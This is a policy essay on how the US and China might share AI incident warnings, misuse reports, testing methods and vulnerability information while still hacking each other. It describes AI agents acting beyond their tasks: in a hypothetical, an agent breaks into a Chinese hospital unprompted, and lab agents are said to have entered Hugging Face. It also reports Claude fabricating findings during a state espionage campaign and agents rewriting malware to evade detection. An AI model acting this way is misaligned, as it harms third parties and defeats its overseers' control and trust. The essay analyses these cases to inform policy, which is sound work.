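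The most intrusive idea comes from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) describes a version of the talks in which the two countries would monitor AI agents in real time under a joint framework. This might catch an escaped agent before its own laboratory noticed. But it would require watching agents at work inside companies, where they handle source code and customers' data. Neither government is likely to let its rival do that, or to include the agents its own hackers use.

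### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose an American laboratory asks an AI agent to collect data on a rare disease. The agent learns that a hospital in Chengdu has unpublished patient records. Without being told to, it rents two servers in Singapore, breaks into the hospital's network through an unknown flaw in its remote-access software, and starts copying files.

| Time since the break-in | What the Chinese side knows | What the American side knows |
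|---|---|---|
| One hour | Hospital staff see strange logins from Singapore and a slow records system. They may suspect extortionists. | The laboratory has an automatic alert about unusual spending on servers, which nobody has read. The government knows nothing. |
| One day | Police know that the intruder used an unknown flaw and worked faster than a person could. There is no ransom note, so they suspect a foreign intelligence service. | The laboratory has found the logs and stopped the agent. It has told the government, which is checking that no American agency was involved. |
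| One week | Investigators have learned that an American company paid for the servers. | The laboratory has reconstructed most of the attack but is unsure whether the agent left anything behind in the hospital's network. |

This timetable flatters the laboratory, since OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents were inside Hugging Face. But even here, the first hour is of no use to diplomats, because the only people who could explain the intrusion have not noticed it. The best time to send a warning is towards the end of the first day, when the laboratory knows whose agent it is and the Chinese police do not. A useful first message would include:

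- when the agent was active and the addresses of the servers it used;
- the hospital accounts and machines it entered;
- what it copied, changed or deleted, as far as the laboratory can tell;
- whether it is still running, and how the laboratory knows;
- what remains uncertain, and the name of an engineer who can answer questions.

The hospital could use this list to block the servers and replace the stolen passwords. It does not need to know how the model works, what prompts the laboratory used or how the laboratory monitors its agents.

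The flaw in the remote-access software is a harder problem. Other attackers can get in the same way unless the hospital closes it, but if the warning described the flaw, Chinese intelligence could use it against American hospitals that may run the same program. The laboratory could report the flaw to the software's maker and advise the hospital to switch off remote access until a repair is ready. Losing remote access would inconvenience the doctors, and any competent investigator could still work out from the advice roughly where to look for the flaw.

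This break-in might not qualify for a warning. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as one that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Copying records from a single hospital might not meet that definition, although the Chinese police would take it seriously. Elmgren and Koh would also send clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels, but after one day, Chinese officials would not know whether a state was responsible.

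A false warning could do harm even if the sender believed it. If the laboratory wrongly reported that it had stopped the agent, the hospital might reconnect its systems while a second copy was still running. If the laboratory named the wrong hospital, doctors there might lose access to records for no reason. A dishonest government could do worse by attaching a "repair tool" that contained spyware. Officials should therefore send information that the hospital can check against its own logs, and they should never send software for it to run.

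Matching logs would show that the sender knew what the agent had done, but not that the intrusion was an accident, because a spy agency would have logs of a deliberate intrusion too. Better evidence might be that the same agent had tried to enter forty other hospitals, including American ones, for the same research task. The laboratory could also let Chinese engineers question its staff. None of this would be proof, but it would take a lot of work to fake.

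If the warning took a week to arrive, the Chinese would already have traced the payment to an American company, and the same explanation would sound like an excuse. By then Beijing might have publicly accused Washington or ordered an intrusion in return. A short, incomplete message on the first day would be better than a thorough one on the seventh, as long as it separated what the laboratory had confirmed from what it was guessing.

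### Reports on misuse

Governments could also tell each other how criminals use AI. Chan's Brookings essay proposes sharing examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour and the individuals or groups possibly involved. Hass and Chan's interview from before the May 2026 summit, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, gives a shorter list, with "categories of threat actors" instead of individuals. Naming categories instead of individuals would make reports much safer to share. If an American official gave Beijing the names of the Changsha students who had used Claude for hacking, the police might arrest them, or an intelligence service might hire them. Beijing might also describe a dissident as a criminal and ask an American company for the dissident's chats.

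A prompt that got a model to write an exploit may work again, so a company should send it to a rival government only after fixing the weakness it exploited. Details of how the company caught the hacker would help other hackers avoid detection, but a report would still be useful without them. It could say, for example, that extortionists are using agents to read victims' accounts and set the ransom, and that they favour a particular kind of stolen login token.

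Anthropic and OpenAI already publish reports like this, and Chinese officials can read them. Sending Beijing the same material would add no risk and little benefit. An official exchange would be most useful if Chinese companies supplied cases in return, since much less is publicly known about how criminals misuse Chinese models.

Before the September talks, Washington floated a plan for American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked attacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The Center for American Progress considers self-policing inadequate after the accidents of 2026. Its objection is strongest for accidents, because a laboratory has reason to hide its own. But a laboratory has less reason to hide misuse by a customer, and may want other laboratories to block that customer too.

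### Common limits

Chan proposes non-binding common guidelines on what models should refuse to do, including shared definitions of high-risk uses. Qi Haotian, in the same collection, suggests that each country adopt basic safeguards in parallel, starting with chemical and biological outputs. Xiao proposes voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled hacking, along with agreed categories of infrastructure that need protection.

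An outline of what AI models should refuse to do gives away few secrets, because both governments know that a model should not help a stranger shut down a hospital. A more detailed list is more sensitive, because a rule against one particular technique for attacking power stations would show that somebody thinks the technique works. Negotiators could avoid this by describing the harm they want to prevent and letting each country write its own technical rules.

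The main objections are political. R Street warns against enforceable limits, which other countries could exploit to catch up with the United States. It points to the Washington Naval Treaty, a 1922 agreement on warships that Japan later abandoned, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a huge scale. MacCarthy and Schonander would not even aim for shared norms at this stage, but Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official they quote, wants the talks to lead to some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Michael O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals but doubts they will be enough while the major powers use advanced technology against each other.

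Limits would also do little about open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander think it would be a mistake to use the talks to press China to restrict these models, since Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies. They instead suggest joint work on making open models harder to alter. Nobody has solved that problem, but a solution would be safe to share, because it would make a rival's models less useful to criminals and no better at hacking.

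### Testing methods

A laboratory that tests a model for hacking wants to know the most the model can do, so its engineers look for the prompts and tools that produce the best performance, a practice called elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling early language models to "think step by step", which greatly improved their results on many tasks. Developers later built the instruction into some products. A method for measuring a model's hacking ability could likewise be used to improve that ability.

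Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, proposes that American and Chinese experts discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They would not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* similarly argues that the two countries could commit to testing military AI before use without exchanging model weights, source code or classified data.

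American testers could explain that they run each task ten times, keep the tasks secret from the people who train the model, and check whether the model succeeded by cheating. A Chinese laboratory that adopted these habits would get more reliable results without making its model better at hacking. The testers would withhold the software that connects the model to its hacking tools, and any task based on an unpatched flaw. Both countries can run their tests with Inspect, a general testing program that the British government's AI Security Institute already publishes.

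Rivals need to send the right people even to discuss harmless methods. According to Singer, the American side brought technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva, while the Chinese side sent foreign-policy officials who wanted to discuss export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to combine senior officials with specialists. They also want each country to adopt good methods for its own benefit, whatever the other does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel" action.

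### Flaws that nobody has repaired

Xiao lists notification of AI vulnerabilities among the subjects for a communication channel. Vulnerabilities are the hardest information to share, because both countries have rules that give their officials a chance to exploit a flaw before anyone fixes it.

Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report newly discovered flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rule also forbids anyone from sharing details of an unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. Its stated purpose is to get flaws repaired, but in 2023 researchers for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced a route by which these reports could reach the Ministry of State Security, which has its own hackers.

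The ministry expects to hear about flaws in foreign software too. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free and very widely used program that records activity on computer systems. The company told the American foundation that maintains Log4j but did not promptly tell the Chinese government, so the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months.

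American agencies decide case by case whether to tell a product's maker about a security flaw they have found. Under rules that the White House published in 2017, officials from intelligence, military and civilian agencies consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do and how valuable the flaw is for spying. The National Security Agency (NSA) provides the secretariat. The rules favour disclosure, and the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but it did not report how many it kept secret.

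A country that keeps a software flaw secret can harm itself as well as its rivals. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and told the company only after somebody had stolen the agency's exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when North Korean hackers used the exploit in a worm called WannaCry. The worm disrupted British hospitals and infected computers in Russia, China and the United States.

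Therefore, neither Washington nor Beijing can assume that the other will use a reported flaw only for defence. Telling a Chinese company privately does not avoid the problem. If an American laboratory tells a Chinese manufacturer about a flaw in its hospital scanner, the manufacturer has to report it to the ministry within two days, probably long before every hospital has a fix.

Sharing a repair is safer than sharing the flaw it fixes. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes that a developer give defenders time to catch up when its new model crosses an agreed threshold of ability, and that China promise to do the same if one of its models takes the lead. Anthropic did something similar with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese,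 and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Chinese users of Chrome or Windows still benefit when Google or Microsoft repairs a flaw, but users of purely Chinese software do not. *Before parity* suggests that Beijing may therefore come to see its push for homegrown software as a weakness.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

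On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This discovery would be even harder to share. In their joint statement, the companies did not name the algorithms or explain the methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect America's newer "post-quantum" standards, whose algorithms are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

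The companies told the American government before they told the public. Washington also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, according to The Record. Public accounts don't mention any other government being briefed. Washington may have told other allies privately, but there is no public sign that anyone gave China or Russia the details.

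A weakness in an algorithm can affect every product that uses it, whereas an ordinary flaw affects one product, which its maker can repair. A bank or ministry may need years to replace all the affected products. Secrecy keeps criminals from exploiting the weakness during that time, but it may also give American and British intelligence an advantage, since the NSA's work includes breaking foreign codes. The announcement does not show that the weaknesses would let the NSA read anybody's messages, but Chinese officials cannot rule it out.

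The advantage may not last. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, so others could presumably find them with models of similar ability, and the best Chinese models are only some months behind. Washington can also help others protect themselves without sharing the details, because the post-quantum standards are public and anyone who adopts them would avoid the affected algorithms.

Beijing may not trust that advice. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had weakened an American standard for generating the random numbers that cryptography needs, and the American standards agency later dropped it. China is working on its own quantum-resistant standards, and in February 2025 a Chinese standards institute invited proposals for the algorithms. A Chinese expert who was told that the old algorithms were unsafe, but not why, might reasonably wonder whether the Americans were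 steering other countries towards new ones they could break. Scientists from both countries could reduce that suspicion by testing the new standards openly, without revealing the weaknesses in the old algorithms.

### Could companies talk to each other instead?

Companies have some advantages over governments. They hold the logs, can close an account in minutes, and do not need a foreign ministry's approval to call another company's engineers. American and Chinese companies have also worked together on AI security. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* reports that Microsoft, Google and Meta joined Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu in a Geneva-based group to develop security standards for language models. The companies dealt with risks such as data leaks and tampering, which they could discuss without revealing a particular flaw.

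Chinese law makes more specific exchanges difficult. A 2021 rule would prevent a Chinese laboratory from telling OpenAI about an unpublished flaw in Chrome, though it could tell Google, which makes Chrome. A separate law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, so an American company that shares secrets with a Chinese one has to assume the Chinese state can learn them.

American export rules restrict the transfer of some hacking tools, and the technology for developing them, to China. The rules exempt disclosing a flaw and responding to an incident, but lawyers may first have to check whether the recipient is acting for a government. Z.ai, whose model helped Hugging Face investigate its break-in, has been on an American trade blacklist since January 2025, so sending it even ordinary technology can require a licence. American companies also risk breaking antitrust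 law when they cooperate with competitors. A 2015 statute protected them when they exchanged information about cyber threats, but it did not cover exchanges with foreign governments.

Publishing information avoids many of these problems because American export controls generally do not apply to published material. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish research on controlling AI systems and making them act as their developers intend. It thinks American laboratories might benefit from publishing some of their research even if China did not reciprocate. That makes sense for a technique that stops agents from escaping, but it would be reckless to publish a flaw that has not been repaired.

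In the hospital example, the laboratory could ask the company in Singapore to shut down the rented servers and report the flaw to the software's maker. Neither step would need help from Washington or Beijing. But someone would still have to tell the hospital which records the agent had copied, and the hospital would tell the police. The laboratory's lawyers might advise it to say nothing, because warning the hospital would mean admitting to breaking into a foreign computer. Companies might be more willing to give such warnings if both governments promised not to use them as evidence against the sender.

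## Can states cooperate against hacking while they hack each other?

Governments that exchanged warnings or testing methods would also be breaking into each other's networks. A sceptic can therefore object to the whole idea of a joint effort against non-state hackers. The objection has three premises:

- governments value their own hacking too highly to give it up;
- they use the same AI models, tools and software flaws as criminals, so anything that weakens criminals would also weaken their own spies;
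- they will not accept rules that bind themselves.

If all this is true, cooperation against "non-state actors" either achieves little, because it leaves out the most capable hackers, or helps governments hide their own hacking, because each can describe its own operations as private crime and its rival's criminals as state agents.

### What each government accuses the other of

The United States accuses China of two kinds of hacking operation. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems and stayed inside some of them for at least five years. Water companies hold little information worth stealing, so the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to cause disruption in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan.

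Salt Typhoon, by contrast, is an espionage group. American agencies believe it broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, according to Greig's *Microsoft* (2026), an article on that company's research into state hackers. The break-ins allegedly gave the group access to communications from the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. American officials were alarmed, but the United States also does this kind of spying. Documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the agency had broken into the servers of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

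China also accuses the NSA of hacking. In 2022 it said the agency had hacked a university in Xi'an that does military research. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said were NSA agents and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. That October, the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had spent years trying to get into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. Power grids and financial networks rely on accurate time, so this would be closer to what Washington says about Volt Typhoon than to ordinary spying. Outsiders cannot confirm most of these accusations, but they are plausible. In 2019, The New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid.

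It is hard to dispute that governments value their own hacking. Even the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi left both countries free to spy on each other's governments.

### The campaign that used Claude

The best-documented state use of AI for hacking is the campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only a handful of successful break-ins.

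People chose the targets and decided when to start attacking, when to use stolen passwords and what data to take. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. The hackers wrote little malware. They mostly used free security-testing tools and put their effort into the software that connected those tools to Claude. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

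Chinese officials gave their usual response, that their government opposes hacking. Some independent security researchers had doubts because Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would have let other companies look for the same intruders, and had not explained how it linked the group to the Chinese state. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic also had to correct its first announcement, which said the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The AI had actually made thousands of requests, often several per second.

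It is reasonable to have these doubts about who was responsible and exactly how much of the work Claude did. They matter less for judging whether states can automate hacking, because hackers working for several other states have since been caught doing much the same.

### Artex

In July 2026 a Chinese engineer published Artex, a program meant to help companies test their own security. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents look for weaknesses and attack them. Artex has no AI model of its own. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), it can use American models such as Claude and GPT, but the attackers' installations mostly ran Chinese ones, especially a cheap family of DeepSeek models with few visible safeguards. The developer withdrew the code in October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it,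 according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026). By then others had copied the code, and a commercial version was on sale.

States and criminals were soon using the same program, Artex. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it, including Salt Typhoon and two North Korean groups. The list also includes Storm-3358, a seemingly ordinary criminal group that hacks for money, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). In South Korea, attackers used Artex to take the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for another attack, on a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, which opened the way to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Such accusations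 also come from outside the United States. Kaspersky, a Russian company, has described Chinese-linked hackers' use of AI tools, according to *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026).

In early December, American officials told The New York Times that hackers tied to China had most likely used Artex to break into systems used by the CIA and the FBI. Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) adds that the Agriculture Department was probably another victim and that the importance of the breaches was unclear. According to Bureau of AI's *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX AI-assisted breaches of CIA platform*, the CIA system was an unclassified platform for analysing public information, and the Chinese embassy rejected the allegations. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account (The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers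 use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*).

A group that Anthropic connects with the Russian state group Midnight Blizzard attacked hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach Ukrainian officials. It had AI agents check whether security software recognised its malware and, if so, rewrite the malware until the software no longer recognised it. The US NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos for offensive operations.

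### Would weakening criminals weaken spies?

Criminals and state hackers share tools, but criminals depend on them more. Artex mostly tries known flaws that the victim has not repaired, and it is easy to detect. Joe Lin, whose American company Twenty sells offensive hacking technology, said that users of such tools gain speed but lose "stealth" and "depth", Constantin reports. If its usual way in is closed, an intelligence service can use a secret flaw, bribe an employee or spend a year on patient work, while a gang that wants money quickly has fewer alternatives.

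Suppose the United States and China each helped their own hospitals install overdue security updates. American spies would lose some access to Chinese hospitals, and Chinese spies would lose some access to American ones. But each government would protect its own patients from criminals who use Artex, even if its rival did nothing. Both governments would probably accept that trade-off.

Stricter safeguards on public AI models would hinder the two governments' hackers even less. The NSA does not have to use the version of Mythos sold to customers, and Chinese agencies can run open-weight models on their own computers. Criminals can run those models too, though they would be some months behind. So the premise that whatever weakens criminals also weakens spies is only partly true. But the sceptic can reply that if Washington asks Chinese companies for limits that would not affect the NSA, Beijing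 has good reason to suspect that the fight against criminals is a cover for keeping an advantage.

### Private hackers who work for governments

China's state hacking relies heavily on contractors. In February 2024, somebody leaked the internal files of i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. A year later, the US Justice Department charged eight of its employees and two Chinese police officers. Prosecutors said that i-Soon billed between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. Agencies requested some of the break-ins, but the company also hacked without a request and then looked for a buyer, offering stolen data to at least 43 police and intelligence offices.

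A company like this is hard to classify. If its staff break into a foreign ministry without orders and later sell the emails to an intelligence officer, Beijing can call the break-in a private crime. Washington can say that the company would never have done it without the state as a customer, and both would be partly right.

Governments also change their descriptions of hacking to suit the audience. Chinese reports call Volt Typhoon a ransomware gang. But according to The Wall Street Journal, Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024 linked Volt Typhoon's intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and the Americans present took this as an indirect admission. If they understood correctly, Beijing was using the operation as a warning while publicly denying it.

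An American politician could easily make the opposite mistake with Artex and call it a Chinese weapon, because its developer is a Chinese citizen and Chinese state hackers use it. But he published it for anyone to download, as security researchers in many countries do with similar tools, and nothing in the FBI's account suggests that the Chinese government asked him to write it. Beijing could likewise use the word "proxies" for the private companies that help with American operations against foreign gangs, and it would be correct if the word includes anyone a government pays.

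### Criminals whom Russia tolerates

In Russia the typical proxy is a criminal gang that the authorities leave alone and sometimes call on. One such gang, Evil Corp, stole large sums from foreign banks and companies. Its leader's father-in-law was a former FSB officer, and in 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency said that before 2019 Russian intelligence had assigned the group to hack and spy on NATO countries. Moscow could describe any theft by such a gang as the work of private criminals, and the victim could never be sure whether that was true.

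In November 2026, Google reported that hackers had used an AI system called exploit_agent to carry out what it considers the first fully automated cyberattack (Otto 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The hackers spoke Russian, but so do millions of people outside Russia, and their language does not link them to the FSB, Russia's security service. A government that already expects the worst of Moscow might still treat the attack as a hostile act by Russia. Many other cases offer less evidence than this one.

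Investigators used to treat a complicated operation against many victims as a sign of a well-funded state. Anthropic now says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible, since one person with AI agents can do what used to take a team. This makes it easier for a state to pass off its work as a gang's, and more likely that an alarmed government will blame a state for a gang's attack. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) similarly argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

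### North Korea and the Binance theft

North Korea's own hackers steal money for the government, so it does not need to hire criminals. On or about October 29, 2026, hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The previous record was about a quarter of that, taken by North Korean hackers from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The FBI and the Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, and asked the industry to block its transactions. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that within days the thieves had moved the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions. American agencies say that such thefts pay for North Korea's weapons programmes (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

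AI's contribution is less clear. Microsoft ranks TraderTraitor among the three North Korean groups that use AI most thoroughly, though people still direct the operations, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). In June the group posed as recruiters for three fake companies, each with its own websites and social media profiles. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation of the theft also described sham job interviews, along with months of preparation and a hijacked AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI.

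The term "non-state actor" fits the theft poorly. The thieves behaved like a gang and stole from a private company, but the North Korean government was responsible. An agreement that covered only non-state hackers would exclude the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. If it covered every theft of this kind, China and Russia would have to take sides against North Korea, which they protect. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea, and China abstained.

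Ambiguity can sometimes help states cooperate, however. In 2020 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with laundering more than $100 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. Chinese police could arrest people like them for money laundering without mentioning North Korea. The Chinese government has a reason to do so, because underground bankers who move stolen cryptocurrency can also help Chinese citizens evade its currency controls.

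### Can spying and cooperation go on together?

Rivals have often cooperated on narrow issues while spying on each other. American and Soviet spies kept working while their governments agreed to report nuclear accidents. Something similar happened with AI in 2026. According to the FBI, hackers had been abusing Artex since at least August. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel. News of the CIA breach came on November 24, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

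This shows that hacking did not prevent an agreement, but is weaker evidence that the agreement will survive. American officials did not publicly blame China for the CIA breach until after the presidents had met, and became more confident in that attribution only in December. Members of Congress may now ask why the administration is sharing anything about AI with a government whose hackers are using AI against the FBI.

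Hacking that AI agents do without being told to is the best case for meaningful cooperation, because governments could promise to report such accidents without giving up any operation. Yet governments' own use of AI makes those reports harder to believe. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) tells defenders to look for an intruder that makes decisions fast, quickly adjusts requests that fail and uses passwords as soon as it finds them. An escaped agent might behave the same way. Now that Salt Typhoon also uses such agents, a victim that sees this pattern has more reason to suspect a spy than when only laboratories had them, and the laboratory's government will need better evidence to show that the intrusion was an accident.

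### Targets that nobody may attack

Rivals could agree on which systems nobody may attack, instead of on which hackers are private. Each government would promise not to disrupt certain systems, such as hospitals, and to stop anyone on its territory who did. This would avoid the argument over proxies, because a government would have the same duty whether the culprit was an officer, a contractor or a teenager. UN members have already endorsed a voluntary norm of this kind for critical infrastructure.

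State hackers could keep such a promise even with highly automated tools. In the campaign that Anthropic exposed, people chose the targets, so they could have left out hospitals. Attacks through suppliers are riskier because a backup company's customers may include clinics the attackers have never heard of, and an agent told to collect every password it can find will not necessarily check whose they are. Governments would have to order their hackers to find out whose systems they had reached before changing or deleting anything.

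Hospitals and the systems that control nuclear weapons are better places to start an agreement than power grids and ports. Attacking a hospital has little military value, and a government that found an intruder in its nuclear control systems might fear that its rival was about to strike. Power grids and ports would be much harder to agree on, because militaries want to disrupt them in a war. A victim also cannot easily tell a spy from a saboteur, since both begin by getting in and staying hidden. A ban on disruption alone would therefore leave the victim guessing about an intruder's purpose, but intelligence services would probably reject a ban on entry because it would also rule out spying.

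Governments do sometimes agree to limit what they do. The United States and China accepted limits on hacking to steal commercial secrets in 2015 and on AI in nuclear decisions in 2024, because they expected to lose little. They might agree not to hack hospitals for the same reason, but they will not give up operations they consider important.

The objection is also still strong against any plan that depends on governments giving up their proxies. If a Russian gang shut down an American hospital, Moscow could say it had looked for the culprits and failed to find them. Washington might doubt this after the REvil arrests, but it could not make the Russian police look harder.

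## How does the race for AI leadership limit cooperation?

Even if the United States and China stopped hacking each other, they would still compete to build the best AI. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes strong joint action very hard. Their rivalry affects talks on AI through the chips used to train models, the American lead, the models each side withholds and the models Chinese companies publish.

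### Chips in the bargain

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Before the September talks, Stan relayed a Nikkei Asia report that Washington's first priority was to curb AI-directed cyberattacks, while Beijing wanted to use the meeting to reopen discussion of the chip controls. The report relied on anonymous sources, but it fits China's behaviour in Geneva in 2024, when its delegation objected to American restrictions. This kind of bargaining, in which a government withholds something its rival wants until the rival gives way on another subject, is called linkage.

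Linkage did not prevent an agreement in September. Bessent and He Lifeng kept chips out of their discussion, and five days later the two governments announced the incident channel without any published concession on chips.

Washington then tightened the controls. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, which let them train models on American chips without importing any. On November 16, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department filed a rule to limit this. It took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments of such chips to Indonesia,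 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. The Treasury also leads the AI talks, so Chinese officials were hearing about cooperation and new restrictions from the same department. Xi still met Trump, and although the AI exchange due in November may not have taken place, there is no evidence that the rule was the reason.

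Linkage can also make Washington go easier on China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Trump's remark still gives critics reason to fear that talks with China weaken enforcement of chip controls.

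Chip controls might also help against criminals. If Chinese laboratories take longer to match the best American models, defenders have more time to fix their software before criminals can download a comparable model. But Beijing is less likely to cooperate by holding back Chinese open-weight models while Washington is trying to slow their development.

### Is it better to negotiate from a lead?

In May, Bessent told CNBC (2026) that the talks with China were possible "because we are in the lead", and doubted that they would be happening if China were as far ahead. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent also considered keeping the lead "of utmost importance".

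Some evidence supports Bessent's view. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes Chinese officials who feared that the United States could turn the model into an offensive weapon. This fear may well have made them keener to talk, but China was interested before Anthropic announced Mythos. It sent a delegation to Geneva in 2024, and Xi proposed cooperation on AI in Busan just over five months before the announcement.

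The state leading in AI might do better to wait before negotiating. If the United States expects its lead to grow, it can hope for better terms next year, but if the lead is shrinking, waiting will weaken its position. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that in June David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months. Others told Axios that China lacked the chips and data to compete at the frontier, regardless of its models' test scores. If waiting means not talking, Washington would also lose a chance to learn about Chinese AI. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, told an Asia Society event that the United States would then be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument would give Chinese officials a reason to avoid talks.

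An article published in China Books Review before the May summit made the opposite argument. It held that credible talks on controlling AI would have to wait until China had comparable models, as nuclear talks had with the Soviet Union. A country that is behind has reason to refuse limits, because they might keep it behind. The article recommended that Washington seek agreement on a few principles while its lead lasted, and offer more only if China's hacking changed measurably. It also warned that the further behind China believes it is, the stronger its incentive for sabotage.

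Nuclear history supports this argument about agreements to set limits, but not about agreements to share warnings. When Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, the United States had six or seven times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. Their first treaty limiting long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. The weaker side could accept a hotline earlier because it did not lock in either side's position in the race.

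For now, the American lead probably means the United States would send more AI warnings than it received, because American models caused all the known break-ins of 2026. Washington might resent this, but AI agents from American laboratories are also the ones China is most likely to mistake for spies.

### Who may use Mythos?

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for defenders. The first partners included no Chinese organisation, and Anthropic did not officially offer any of its Claude models in China.

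Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China complained that Chinese software companies were "completely excluded". Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same open-source software as everyone else, and Mythos had found serious flaws in it. The analysts expected Chinese companies to have to find and patch these flaws themselves, which would leave their systems exposed for longer. They were partly right, because only the partners know about a flaw until someone publishes a fix. Another Chinese commentator imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies that wanted to be safe.

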